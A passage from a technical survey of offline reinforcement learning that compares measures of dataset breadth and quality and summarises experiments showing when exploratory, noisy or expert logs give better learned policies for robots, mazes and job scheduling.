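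Hollenstein and colleagues therefore also tried an estimator that compares how many of a point's neighbours come from the data with how many come from a uniform sample. To imitate an agent that keeps hitting the limits of its space, they expanded a uniform cloud of points past the boundary and moved every outside point back to the edge. Only the neighbour-ratio estimator correctly showed breadth falling once the cloud outgrew the space. The plain nearest-neighbour estimator seemed to do better on two clusters that moved apart. The choice of estimator can therefore change which of two datasets looks broader.

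Distances also depend on units. Recording the position of the robot arm's gripper in centimetres instead of metres raises the estimated entropy by log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, for each coordinate, although the data is the same. Combining states and actions in one distance raises a similar problem. Hopper has 11 state dimensions and 3 action dimensions, so differences between states would dominate. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) multiplies each action dimension by √(11/3), or about 1.9, to give actions and states equal weight. For a simulated four-legged robot with 111 state and 8 action dimensions, the factor is 3.7. These factors are reasonable conventions, but they do not reflect how much a change in state or action affects the return.

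Hollenstein and colleagues recommend replacing the uniform reference when something is known about the task, such as the goal's rough location. For a robot arm that can reach the same point with many different joint angles, they suggest measuring the spread of hand positions instead of joint angles.

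## Breadth against quality in controlled experiments

Most ways of making a log broader, such as adding noise, random actions or data from early versions of an agent, usually also lower its average return. Broad logs are often larger too, so two logs being compared tend to differ in breadth, return and size at once. The outcome also depends on the learning method. Behaviour cloning copies bad actions along with good ones, whereas a method that learns values can use a bad action as evidence of what to avoid.

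### Nine algorithms on 150 datasets

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares methods on logs that differ in both breadth and quality. It measures breadth by SACo, the number of distinct state-action pairs relative to a replay dataset of the same size. For quality it introduces trajectory quality (TQ):

$$\text{TQ}(D) = \frac{\bar g(D) - \bar g(D_{\min})}{\bar g(D_{\text{expert}}) - \bar g(D_{\min})}$$

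Here ḡ is the average return of the trajectories in a dataset, D_min comes from a random policy, and D_expert from the best policy found during online training. If the random policy has an average return of 20 and the best policy 200, a dataset with an average return of 110 has a TQ of 0.5.

The experiment used six deterministic environments: two classic control tasks, two grid worlds and two simplified Atari games. In each environment, the researchers collected data in five ways (random, expert, noisy expert, a mixture of random and expert, and the replay of a learning DQN agent) with five random seeds per method, for a total of 150 datasets. All datasets from one environment had the same number of transitions (two million for the simplified Atari games and 100,000 for the rest), so size cannot explain the differences between them. Training nine algorithms five times on every dataset took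 6,750 runs.

| Family | Algorithms | Where they did well |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | behaviour cloning | high TQ |
| Unconstrained Q-learning | DQN, QR-DQN, REM | high SACo |
| Value of the behaviour policy, then a greedy choice | behaviour value estimation, Monte Carlo estimation | mostly high SACo, but very sensitive to the environment and dataset |
| Close to the behaviour policy | BCQ, CQL, critic regularised regression | high TQ, high SACo, or moderate values of both |

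On logs with high TQ, plain cloning beat the DQN family and performed about as well as the best offline algorithms. The constrained methods (the study includes CQL, because its penalty has a similar effect) beat the DQN family on average, and especially on logs with high TQ and low SACo, which leave the most actions unseen. The third family estimates the value of the logged behaviour, which avoids taking a maximum during training, but it then picks the action with the highest estimate without any constraint. It therefore gains less from broad data than Q-learning does and is just as prone to errors from unseen actions on narrow data. Replay data worked well across algorithms, which *A Dataset Perspective* attributes to its balance of TQ and SACo.

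The design favours breadth and unconstrained learning in two ways. The environments were deterministic, so a log lost little by including only a few samples of each transition. The researchers also tested each policy in the environment at regular intervals during training and reported the best result. A DQN run that finds a good policy once and then collapses therefore gets a high score, but a user who cannot test policies would not know when to stop training. The main experiments covered only discrete actions, with some initial results on continuous ones.

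The researchers also did not vary TQ and SACo independently. Expert data had high TQ and low SACo, while random and mixed data had low TQ and high SACo. The table is therefore better evidence about which kinds of dataset suit a method than about the separate effect of each property.

TQ is also an average, so logs with different contents can have the same TQ. If a fifth of the trajectories come from the expert and the rest from a random policy, TQ is 0.2. It is also 0.2 if every trajectory scores 0.2, but only the first log contains the expert's solution.

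### Predicting whether a log is worth using

Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021), in *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an indicator that distinguishes these two cases. They had in mind a company with many logs and the resources to work on only some of them. Their estimated relative return improvement (ERI) compares the best trajectory with the average one:

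$$\text{ERI} = \frac{\max R - \bar R}{\bar R}$$

If the expert's return is 1 and the random policy's is 0, ERI is 4 for the log that is one-fifth expert and 0 for the uniformly mediocre one. A second indicator, estimated action stochasticity (EAS), is the standard deviation predicted by a Gaussian model of the behaviour policy, averaged over the logged states. A combined indicator ranks the datasets by both and gives the ERI rank twice the weight.

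Swazinna and colleagues tested the indicators on 28 benchmark datasets, 12 from simulated robots and 16 from a simulated industrial control task. They compared how each indicator ranked the datasets with published results, measured as the relative improvement of offline algorithms over each dataset's average return. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Indicator | Robots | Industrial task | Industrial task, without the five logs from a bad policy |
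|---|---|---|---|
| ERI | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| EAS | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Combined | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

If a company had used the combined indicator to choose half of the datasets in each group, 12 of its 14 choices would have been in the half that improved more.

Randomness alone was a weak predictor. In the industrial task, the bad policy performed so poorly that random actions raised the average return of its logs, which left less room for improvement. In the robot tasks, relative improvement over the random log ranged from barely above zero for Hopper to about 4.5 for the two-legged Walker and almost 16 for HalfCheetah. Swazinna and colleagues also tested the volume of the smallest box around the visited states and found no correlation with either exploration or performance.

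The indicators are less informative than these correlations suggest. ERI and the measured improvement both divide by the log's average return, so a low average raises both and creates part of the correlation between them. Relative improvement also differs from final performance, since an expert log leaves little room for improvement but may still yield the best policy. Finally, no property of the data is enough to predict every failure of an algorithm. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, for example, CQL's final return was below the log's average, although copying the better half of the transitions would have raised the return by 50%.

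The Gaussian model behind EAS can produce misleading rankings for multi-modal logs. In the earlier table of headings, the two careful operators choose headings 5 and 12, which gives a standard deviation of 3.5 and an entropy of 1 bit. The unsteady operator spreads choices evenly over headings 1 to 8, which gives a standard deviation of 2.3 and an entropy of 3 bits. EAS would rank the two careful operators as the more exploratory source despite their lower entropy.

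### Cloning an expert or learning values

When a log comes from an expert, cloning seems the natural choice. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out when learning values is still worthwhile. They assume that no trajectory has a return above 1, as in a task with a single reward for success. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, S the number of states and N the number of transitions. Apart from constants and logarithms, the loss relative to the optimal policy is at most

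$$\text{cloning:}\quad \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{conservative learning:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{N}} + \frac{C^*SH}{N}$$

C\* is again the concentrability coefficient for the optimal policy, and the conservative algorithm is a refined version of the one that subtracts a count-based penalty in every backup. In the cloning bound, the first term is the loss from copying suboptimal behaviour, which more data does not reduce. The second term comes from states missing from the log, where the cloned policy acts at random.

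With 100 states, a horizon of 100 and a million transitions, the bounds are as follows.

| C\* | Cloning | Conservative learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure expert data) | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 2 | above 1, so no guarantee | 0.16 |

A hundred times as much data would lower the conservative bound in the middle row to 0.01, while the cloning bound would stay at 0.50. These are upper limits, so they show how each method's guarantee degrades and do not predict actual scores.

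Kumar and colleagues also prove that, with pure expert data, every algorithm loses at least on the order of SH/N in some environment. Cloning already matches this lower bound. Rewards do not help in the worst case because they give no information about what to do in states that never appear in the log.

However, C\* is rarely exactly 1. Human experts make occasional mistakes, and even a flawless expert's log has a C\* above 1 if the robot later starts from different positions, because the optimal policy then visits states in different proportions.

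Value learning can also benefit from the structure of the task. Kumar and colleagues call a state non-critical if many of its actions are nearly as good as the best one and the rest are clearly worse. For the robot arm, states beside the mug are critical, but most states in the open part of the table are non-critical because many headings bring the cube closer to its target. A value learner can choose any of these headings, whereas a cloned policy has to reproduce the operator's choice.

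They prove that a policy-constraint method does at least as well as cloning, up to constants, if every policy spends at most 1/H of its time in critical states, where H is the effective horizon. The proof assumes that states appear in the log as often as the optimal policy visits them, and that the log contains every action in every state a minimum number of times. A deterministic expert's log does not contain every action, so the result applies to data with an expert's states and a much broader choice of actions, not to ordinary demonstrations.

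For noisy data, the condition concerns the pairs that the optimal policy uses. Suppose that every pair on which it spends at least b/H of its time makes up at least a share b of the log. The conservative algorithm's loss is then at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{bN}} + \frac{H}{bN} + \sqrt{b} + \frac{C^*S}{N}$$

Kumar and colleagues choose b of the order √H/N and obtain a bound on the loss that grows with √H, compared with H for cloning an equal amount of expert data. The √H bound is uninformative as an absolute guarantee because no policy can lose more than 1 in this setting, but a larger b gives a meaningful bound. With a horizon of 100, a million transitions and b = 0.01, the first three terms add up to 0.21. Only the last term depends on the number of states, and with 10,000 states it adds 0.01 times C\*. With that many states, the cloning bound for pure expert data reaches 1.

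The theoretical advantage of noisy data therefore appears in large problems and requires a favourable log. At b = 0.01, every state-action pair that the optimal policy visits at least 0.01% of the time must make up at least 1% of the log, so a log can contain at most 100 such pairs.

Cloning can make some use of rewards by copying only the trajectories with the highest returns. This lowers C\*, but keeping the best 10% of the log also makes the SH/N term ten times larger.

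### Scores on expert and noisy-expert data

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions with CQL. The clearest results come from three multi-stage tasks in which a simulated robot arm works from camera images and earns a reward only for success. A scripted expert produced the expert log. The noisy log was the same size but came from a noisy version of that expert and included failed attempts. The table gives success rates in per cent.

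| Task | Cloning, expert log | CQL, expert log | CQL with tuning, expert log | CQL, noisy-expert log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open-grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| close-open-grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| pick-place-open-grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Switching from behaviour cloning to tuned CQL on the same expert log raised success by 9 to 32 points. Replacing the expert log with the noisy one raised it by another 41 to 62 points. The noisy log was no larger and its behaviour was worse, so the extra gain must come from what the noise added to the data.

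Without the tuning, CQL generally did worse than cloning. The tuning adjusted the capacity of the networks using only signals from offline training. Cloning also had an advantage, because its scores come from the best checkpoint found during training.

Results on other expert data were closer. In a medium maze with a simulated four-legged robot (AntMaze), tuned CQL reached 55.9% and cloning 53.2%. When the log contained more varied starting positions, CQL reached 67.0% and cloning 55.2%. In a larger maze with expert data, cloning reached 4.8% and CQL never succeeded. On human demonstrations with a simulated robot hand, CQL scored higher than cloning at hammering (78.1% against 71.0%) and lower at opening a door (79.1% against 86.3%), with standard deviations of about five to nine points on both.

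Small grid worlds matched the theory more closely. Cloning did best on exact expert data, but the value learners did much better than cloning when the log and the test had different starting positions. Their advantage also grew with the share of random data. On seven Atari games, CQL trained on data from earlier versions of an agent clearly beat cloning of the final expert. A method that estimated the value of the logged behaviour and then improved on it once did significantly worse than CQL on the same noisy data. One improvement step cannot do much when good actions are rare in the log and the learner has to stitch them together.

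### Why noise can help, and when it does not

A learned policy with a 1% chance of making a small mistake at each step will make at least one in 63% of 100-step attempts. A perfect operator never lets the gripper drift towards the mug, so the expert log contains no example of steering it back. A noisy operator lets it drift regularly, so the noisy log contains both recoveries and examples of what happens without one. These failures also correct a value learner's overestimates of bad actions that are missing from an expert log.

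The benefit depends on the learner using rewards, because a cloned policy reproduces the drift as well as the recovery. It also depends on mistakes being reversible. Uniformly random behaviour almost never completes the ten-step lock, and tasks where every state is critical, such as walking along a cliff edge, have the same problem.

Noise also uses up part of a limited number of transitions, which does the most harm when outcomes are highly random. Noise brings little benefit if an expert log is already large enough for cloning to make few mistakes and the robot will start from the same positions as in the log.

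### Values, policies and unfamiliar states

A broad log could improve value estimates, give the policy more to learn from, or include states that the policy will meet later. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, separated these effects in 15,488 training runs. They used methods that first learn a Q-function and only then extract a policy from it, so they could vary the amount of data for each stage independently. The experiments covered eight environments, three ways to learn values and three ways to extract a policy.

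Two of the extraction methods use quite different objectives:

$$\text{AWR:}\quad \max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\alpha(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a|s)\Big] \qquad\quad \text{DDPG+BC:}\quad \max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[Q(s,\mu^\pi(s))+\alpha\log\pi(a|s)\Big]$$

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) clones the logged actions, giving better actions larger weights. DDPG+BC moves the policy's average action μ^π(*s*) in the direction that raises the Q-value, while a cloning term keeps it near the logged actions. The third method samples several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

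The choice of policy extraction method often mattered more than the choice of value learner, and it mattered most on exploratory data. With IQL as the value learner, AWR scored an average of 99 and DDPG+BC scored 191 on a very diverse, low-quality log for a walking robot. On a standard benchmark log for Hopper, they scored 53 and 52. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value learner.

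Park and colleagues attribute the gap to two limits on how AWR uses a broad log. Its actions stay within the range spanned by the logged ones, while DDPG+BC can go slightly beyond them. AWR also puts most of its weight on a few transitions. A transition with weight e^10 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e^2, so the policy can end up training on little effective data and overfitting. A learner may therefore get good values from a broad log and still produce a poor policy.

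To study unfamiliar states, Park and colleagues took agents trained offline with IQL on six tasks and let them continue learning online. They measured how far each policy's actions were from a trained expert's. During online learning, this distance often did not change on states from the training log or on held-out states from the same source. It shrank on the states that the policy itself visited, and the distance on those states was the best predictor of performance. The offline agents had apparently learned about as much as they could about the logged states, and were limited by their behaviour on other states.

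Distance to one expert is an imperfect measure, because a policy that passes the mug on the left counts as wrong if the expert passes on the right. This flaw does not explain the main pattern, though, since the same measure stayed about the same on logged states and improved on visited ones.

Park and colleagues then tested breadth against quality directly by collecting logs from expert policies with different amounts of noise added to their actions. They did this for a maze task and for turning a pen with a robot hand, and compared the results at several data sizes. Performance generally improved with more noise. Because the noise lowered the quality of the actions, the improvement most plausibly came from wider state coverage. With little data, AWR again failed to make full use of the broader maze logs, while DDPG+BC benefited from them.

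Their advice is to put coverage ahead of optimality when collecting data, particularly around states that the optimal policy is likely to visit. If collecting new data is impossible, part of the same problem can be addressed at test time by nudging each action in the direction that raises its Q-value:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

This correction improved on ordinary IQL in many of the eight tasks they tried.

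### The same maze with different logs

OGBench can be used to check this advice because it provides "navigate", "stitch" and "explore" logs for the same maze. The robot makes long, purposeful trips in the navigate logs, makes trips of at most four cells in the stitch logs, and receives a new random direction every ten steps in the explore logs. The table gives the four-legged robot's success rates, in per cent, from Park and colleagues' benchmark results. CRL learns the value of the logged behaviour, GCIVL is a goal-directed variant of IQL, and HIQL uses a GCIVL value function to train one policy that picks subgoals and another that reaches them.

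| Method | Medium: navigate | Medium: stitch | Medium: explore | Large: navigate | Large: stitch | Large: explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with goals | 29 | 45 | 2 | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| CRL | 95 | 53 | 3 | 83 | 11 | 0 |
| GCIVL | 72 | 44 | 19 | 16 | 18 | 10 |
| HIQL | 96 | 94 | 37 | 91 | 67 | 4 |

The explore logs have high coverage and five million transitions, compared with one million in the navigate logs. Training on the explore logs still gave much worse results in nearly every case, so neither coverage nor size made up for the lack of purposeful behaviour.

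This result conflicts with the advice only if all breadth is equally useful. The noisy experts in the previous experiment still headed for their goals, so their extra coverage lay around useful routes. The explore robot passes through the same corridors but rarely makes sustained progress through them. A learner has to piece together a long route from many short, noisy fragments of its data, and small value errors can build up along the way.

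A third maze of the same size as the large one contains teleporters that send the robot to random exits. There, HIQL reached 42% with navigate data and 34% with explore data, and GCIVL reached 39% and 32%. The gap is smaller possibly because teleporters carry even an aimless robot across the maze, so the log contains long-distance connections that random walking alone would not produce.

Trajectory length matters separately from quality. Trips in the stitch logs are just as purposeful as those in the navigate logs, but CRL's score in the large maze was 11% with the stitch logs, down from 83% with the navigate logs. CRL estimates the value of the logged behaviour, and no trip in the stitch logs covers more than four cells. HIQL, which approximates the optimal value function, can join these short trips and still reached 67%.

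A controlled comparison of two logs requires everything else to stay the same. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* uses OGBench's "play" data for robot-arm tasks with numerical states and its broader "noisy" data for the same tasks with camera images. Its scores cannot be used to tell which log is better, because the input changes too.

### New tasks and disturbances

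Whether breadth or quality matters more can also depend on the test conditions. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* compares expert and medium-expert logs for legged robots. Policies trained on the two logs earned similar average rewards under normal conditions and when the robot's actions were randomly disturbed. Under disturbances chosen to do the most harm, policies trained on the medium-expert log earned higher and less variable rewards. The extra coverage in that log made little difference until the disturbances pushed the robot off the expert's usual path.

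For new tasks, the evidence is less favourable to low-quality data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the training history of a team of simulated warehouse robots into low-quality data (the first two-thirds) and high-quality data (the final third). High-quality data improved all three algorithms on the training tasks but helped only marginally on new ones. Low-quality data gave the worst results on both. The early data probably contained more varied behaviour, but variety within the training tasks does not necessarily prepare a policy for new ones.

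Variety across tasks seems more useful for that purpose. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) studies sequence models that adapt to a new task from the experience in their input, without further training. All methods did better when the data covered more target tasks and when it contained more learning histories per target. In one environment, a method that only imitates the learning histories did much worse when each target appeared just once. The value-based methods came close to their best results with far less repetition once there were enough targets. But adding targets or histories also adds data, so this comparison does not separate the effect of coverage from that of dataset size.

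### When random data beats expert data

In job scheduling, random data can be the best training source. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* trains CDQAC, an actor-critic method with a CQL penalty, on schedules generated by simple dispatching rules, a genetic algorithm or random choices. The table shows how much longer the resulting schedules were than the best known, in per cent, so lower is better. The first row covers the best schedules from each source, and the other rows cover learned policies that always take their top-ranked action.

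| | Dispatching rules | Genetic algorithm | Both | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the log | 14.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 28.2 |
| CDQAC | 12.3 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| IQL | 19.9 | 20.7 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
| Behaviour cloning | 29.1 | 13.9 | 22.4 | 21.9 |

Cloning did best with the genetic algorithm's data, as expected. CDQAC did best with random data, although the random schedules were by far the worst. IQL did worst with random data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* suggests this is because coverage matters mainly when unseen actions enter the training targets, which IQL prevents. TD3-AWR, which extracts its policy by weighted cloning as IQL does, did best with random data in the same test, which is evidence against weighted cloning as the cause of IQL's result.

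Across these logs and noisier versions of the dispatching-rule data, the rank correlation between SACo and CDQAC's gap was −0.95, while TQ had no significant correlation with the gap. Part of the SACo result reflects log size. For each problem, the logs contained 16 schedules from dispatching rules, 100 random ones and 200 from the genetic algorithm. The random log had 7.7 times as many distinct state-action pairs as the dispatching-rule log, but also 6.25 times as many schedules. The comparison with the genetic algorithm's log is more convincing because the random log was half as large, yet it contained 2.6 times as many distinct pairs and gave a better policy.

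*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* attributes the success of random data to all schedules having the same number of steps and to a reward that reflects how each choice affects the schedule's final length. It removes these features one at a time in smaller problems, with the following results for CDQAC.

| Training log | Standard | Episodes may end early | Cruder reward | Reward only at the end |
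|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 11.9 | 27.4 | 19.8 | 13.7 |
| Genetic algorithm | 11.9 | 38.0 | 17.6 | 12.9 |
| Both | 11.9 | 33.8 | 17.7 | 12.9 |
| Random | 11.6 | 39.1 | 20.5 | 13.7 |

Random data ranked first in the standard version but last in all three variants, though its lead in the standard version was within the variation between runs, as were several of the differences in the variants. Early endings reduced performance the most. With a 10% chance of stopping at each step, only about one schedule in 200 reaches its fiftieth step, so the log contains almost no data on how to finish a schedule.

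## Datasets collected for diversity

Most of the logs in the previous sections came from a person or program pursuing a particular task. Sometimes the team that will train the learner can also choose the behaviour policy. It can record a noisy expert if it knows the task in advance. Otherwise it has no expert to record and needs a log that a learner could use for many tasks.

### Explore first, choose the task later

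In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a procedure and a benchmark called ExORL (exploratory data for offline reinforcement learning). A program first explores an environment without a task and records each state, action and next state. The researchers then pick a task and use its reward function to add a reward to every transition. An offline method learns a policy from the completed log.

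The robot arm could push the cube around the table for a week with no target. Researchers could then use the same recording for different tasks by adding a reward for reaching the left edge or the right edge. This works only if the recording contains everything the reward depends on. If it leaves out the mug's position, nobody can add a penalty for knocking the mug over.

The explorer must still maximise some reward, so it generates its own. ExORL collects data with eight methods that do this, from three families, and with a ninth that chooses actions uniformly at random.

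| Family | What earns the explorer a reward | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | outcomes or states that a model predicts badly | ICM, Disagreement, RND |
| Data-based | states far from those already visited | APT, Proto |
| Competence-based | a set of clearly different skills | DIAYN, SMM, APS |

Dasagi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating task-agnostic exploration for fixed-batch learning of arbitrary future tasks*, had tested a similar procedure earlier. They give the rewards for random network distillation (RND) and "Diversity Is All You Need" (DIAYN) as

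$$r_{\text{RND}}(s)=\lVert f(s)-\hat f(s)\rVert \qquad\qquad r_{\text{DIAYN}}(s)=\log P(\text{skill}\,|\,s)$$

In RND, *f* is a network with fixed random weights, and a second network *f̂* is trained to reproduce its output on the visited states. The error is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks with repeated visits, which encourages the explorer to seek new states. DIAYN trains several policies, called skills, and rewards each one for reaching states from which a classifier can identify the skill in use.

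An RND log therefore contains data from many successive policies, none of which settles on a task. These two rewards depend only on states, so the log's coverage of actions within a state depends on the explorer's noise and on how much its policy changes.

### Plain TD3 on exploratory data

In each environment, every collector gathered a million transitions, or 1,000 episodes. Yarats and colleagues then trained five learners on the relabelled logs: behaviour cloning, CQL, TD3+BC, critic regularised regression (CRR) and plain TD3. CRR clones only the logged actions to which its critic assigns high values. Plain TD3 has no safeguard against unseen actions.

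TD3 usually did best. On a pole-balancing task (Cartpole) and a reaching task with the Jaco robot arm, offline learning matched or exceeded online training. For the two-legged Walker, training on a single log nearly solved both standing and walking, but performance on running was further from optimal.

TD3's lead over the constrained methods may be partly due to tuning. Yarats and colleagues tuned the offline methods on data from an agent learning to run, then used the same settings on exploratory data. A constraint that suits task-directed behaviour may be too strict for exploratory data.

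They also compared exploratory data with the usual kind, the replay buffer of an agent learning one task. One Walker log came from an agent learning to stand, and the other from reward-free exploration with Proto. TD3 scored 106% higher on average across standing, walking, running and flipping with the exploratory log. The agent that collected the task-specific log was trained on only one of these tasks, so the figure mostly measures how well each log transfers to new tasks. The choice of TD3 also favours the exploratory log, because TD3+BC was the strongest learner on task-specific data.

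A further test added an intermediate log, collected by an agent that maximised the sum of the task reward and Proto's exploration reward. Offline agents could learn to walk from this log when the original task was standing, but could not learn to run backwards when the original task was running forwards. Standing is part of walking, while running forwards and running backwards involve quite different states. Agents learned both new tasks from purely exploratory data and neither from purely task-specific data.

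A modest amount of exploratory data provided most of this benefit. Yarats and colleagues mixed exploratory and task-specific data in different proportions, keeping the total at a million transitions. With 25% exploratory data, TD3 did nearly as well on the new tasks as with 100%. On the original task, TD3 needed only a relatively small share of exploratory data to match TD3+BC trained on task-specific data alone. TD3+BC and behaviour cloning benefited much less from the mixtures.

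Larger logs generally gave better results, but on Walker's running task the gains began to level off by ten million transitions. DIAYN's data gave the best results when data was scarce, and ICM's when it was plentiful. Discarding the early part of ICM's data and training only on later portions reduced performance.

### Where exploration fell short

On the Jaco arm, random actions produced better data than all eight exploration methods. Yarats and colleagues attribute this to over-exploration. These methods moved the arm into positions outside its workspace, where it earned little reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting position. The exploration rewards give equal weight to all novelty, although much of it may be irrelevant to any later task.

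The policies for making the Cheetah robot run stayed well below the optimum, probably because the explorers rarely reached the fast gaits that earn high rewards. A learner can combine fragments of a log, but it can't easily assemble a fast gait from a log that contains hardly any fast movement.

Dasagi and colleagues had also found that simple randomness could beat deliberate exploration. On HalfCheetah, drawing a new random linear policy for every episode produced much better data than many of the more elaborate methods. Unlike the independent random actions in ExORL, which tend to cancel out, a random linear policy responds to a given state in the same way throughout an episode, so it can carry the robot far from its starting point.

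Their test on a real seven-jointed arm was less encouraging. After offline training on 200,000 exploratory transitions, even the best combinations of collector and learner came no closer than 30 centimetres to the target. When random linear policies collected the data, the distance was 46 or 47 centimetres, depending on the learner.

### Why no constraint was needed

TD3's success in ExORL seems to contradict the earlier Hopper experiment, in which unconstrained learning failed on a diverse replay buffer. Both logs contained a million transitions, so size cannot explain the different results. The experiments differed in several ways, and researchers have tested only some of these differences.

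One difference is the learning algorithm. The Hopper experiment used DDPG, but TD3 performed well on a re-creation of that experiment's log. Across three simulated robots, *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that offline TD3 matched BCQ and significantly outperformed the agent that had collected the data. DDPG's weakness therefore explains much of the original failure. But TD3 is not reliable on every log, because in ExORL it needed some exploratory data to match TD3+BC on the original task.

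In the mixing experiment, exploratory data improved TD3's results while the learner, the task and the log's size stayed fixed. This is good evidence that the content of the log matters, though it does not separate the effect of better state coverage from that of more varied actions.

A larger study, *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024), supports this but also limits the conclusion. It collected logs from agents trained on different tasks with four simulated robots. It then compared learning from the target task's data alone with learning from a larger log that also included data from other tasks and, for every robot except the humanoid, from RND exploration. The table sums the four robots' average scores, where 100 for each robot corresponds to the best logged trajectory. AWAC trains its policy by weighted cloning.

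| Method | Target-task data, small networks | Mixed data, small networks | Mixed data, large networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 184 | 240 | 203 |
| TD3+BC | 327 | 276 | 370 |
| AWAC | 356 | 276 | 356 |
| IQL | 360 | 285 | 373 |

With small networks, adding the extra data to the log helped TD3 but harmed the other three methods. TD3's total was still the lowest. On the humanoid robot, it scored about 4 with either log, so diversity did not help it there. TD3's advantage in ExORL seems to depend on the log containing little good behaviour for the constrained methods to stay close to.

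Cetin and colleagues tested several reasons why the extra data harmed the constrained methods. Larger networks recovered most of the lost performance, while additional critics helped only slightly. To test whether the policies were too cautious, they sampled 50 actions from the trained policy at each step and took the one with the highest Q-value. This helped on a four-legged robot but hurt on the humanoid. Network size therefore explains much of the constrained methods' difficulty with mixed data, but not TD3's success, since TD3 did worse with larger networks. It is unclear whether larger networks would have closed the gap in ExORL, where every learner used two layers of 1,024 units, compared with five layers of that size in Cetin and colleagues' large policy networks.

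Size did not distinguish the Hopper log from ExORL's, but it does affect whether a learner needs a safeguard. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, studied forward-backward representations, which train on a reward-free log and can then produce a policy for any given reward. As in Q-learning, the training targets include actions absent from the log. Estimated values rose as the logs became smaller or less diverse, although the policies' actual returns were poor. Adding a CQL-style penalty multiplied the score by 2.5 on 100,000 transitions of RND data, but barely changed it on the full RND log (390 with the penalty, 389 without).

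The source of the data made a much larger difference at full size. Without the penalty, the model scored 389 with RND data, 269 with DIAYN data and 111 with random data. The penalty raised the score for random data by only about 20 points.

Jeen and colleagues removed every action with a leftward component from an RND log of a maze. The remaining data were still sufficient for reaching two goals. The unpenalised model overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither goal, while the penalised model reached both. An unconstrained learner can therefore fail even on a log that covers many states if the log systematically lacks one kind of action.

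The rule for ending an episode is a plausible but untested explanation. A fall ends the episode in Hopper, while ExORL's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so even an exploration policy that moves badly collects data for the full episode. Early endings made random data much less useful in the job-scheduling study, but none of the experiments described here varied this rule for a robot while keeping the learner and the collector fixed.

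### Behavioural entropy as a collection objective

Data-based explorers usually try to maximise the Shannon entropy of the states they visit. *Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, replaces it with behavioural entropy. This measure first transforms each probability with a function that behavioural economists use to describe how people misjudge probabilities:

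$$w(p)=e^{-\beta(-\log p)^{\alpha}} \qquad\qquad H^B=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}w(p_i)\log w(p_i)$$

M is the number of possible states, and α and β are parameters (β is not the behaviour policy here). When β = (log M)^(1−α), *w* leaves a probability of 1/M unchanged. With this β, *w*(*p*) equals *p* at α = 1, and the formula gives Shannon entropy.

Suppose an explorer spends 91% of its time in one of ten states and 1% in each of the others. At α = 0.5, a probability of 1% counts as 3.9%, and the entropy is 2.05 bits. At α = 1 it is 0.72 bits, and at α = 2, where 1% counts as only 0.01%, it is 0.02 bits. Even coverage gives 3.32 bits in all three cases. Entropy can therefore be substantial at a low α even when most states are rarely visited, while at a high α it stays near zero until coverage is fairly even. Uniform coverage maximises all of these objectives and is the minimax choice when nothing is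 known about the task, but the objectives rank uneven distributions differently.

With continuous states, a nearest-neighbour density estimate leads to the reward

$$r = R\,e^{-\beta(\log(R+c))^{\alpha}}\,\big(\log(R+c)\big)^{\alpha}$$

where R is the distance from a state to its *k*-th nearest neighbour and *c* is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The leading R corrects for the fact that the samples come from the same distribution whose entropy is being estimated. At α = β = 1, the reward is close to log(R + *c*), the usual reward for Shannon entropy, when R is much larger than *c*. The practical version makes several approximations. It drops some constants, treats the state as one-dimensional in the formula, and sets M to the number of features that describe a state. The proof that uniform coverage gives the maximum assumes that M counts the possible states, so it does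 not directly cover this version.

TD3, CQL and CRR were each trained on logs of 500,000 transitions each from Walker and a four-legged robot. The table shows the best score for each exploration objective. The experiments also included training on a Shannon-entropy log of three million transitions.

| Task | Behavioural | Rényi | Shannon | RND | SMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 990 | 989 | 955 | 948 | 496 |
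| Walker, walk | 905 | 878 | 896 | 736 | 409 |
| Walker, run | 385 | 441 | 361 | 341 | 140 |
| Four-legged, walk | 845 | 777 | 756 | 699 | 425 |
| Four-legged, run | 522 | 491 | 490 | 491 | 275 |

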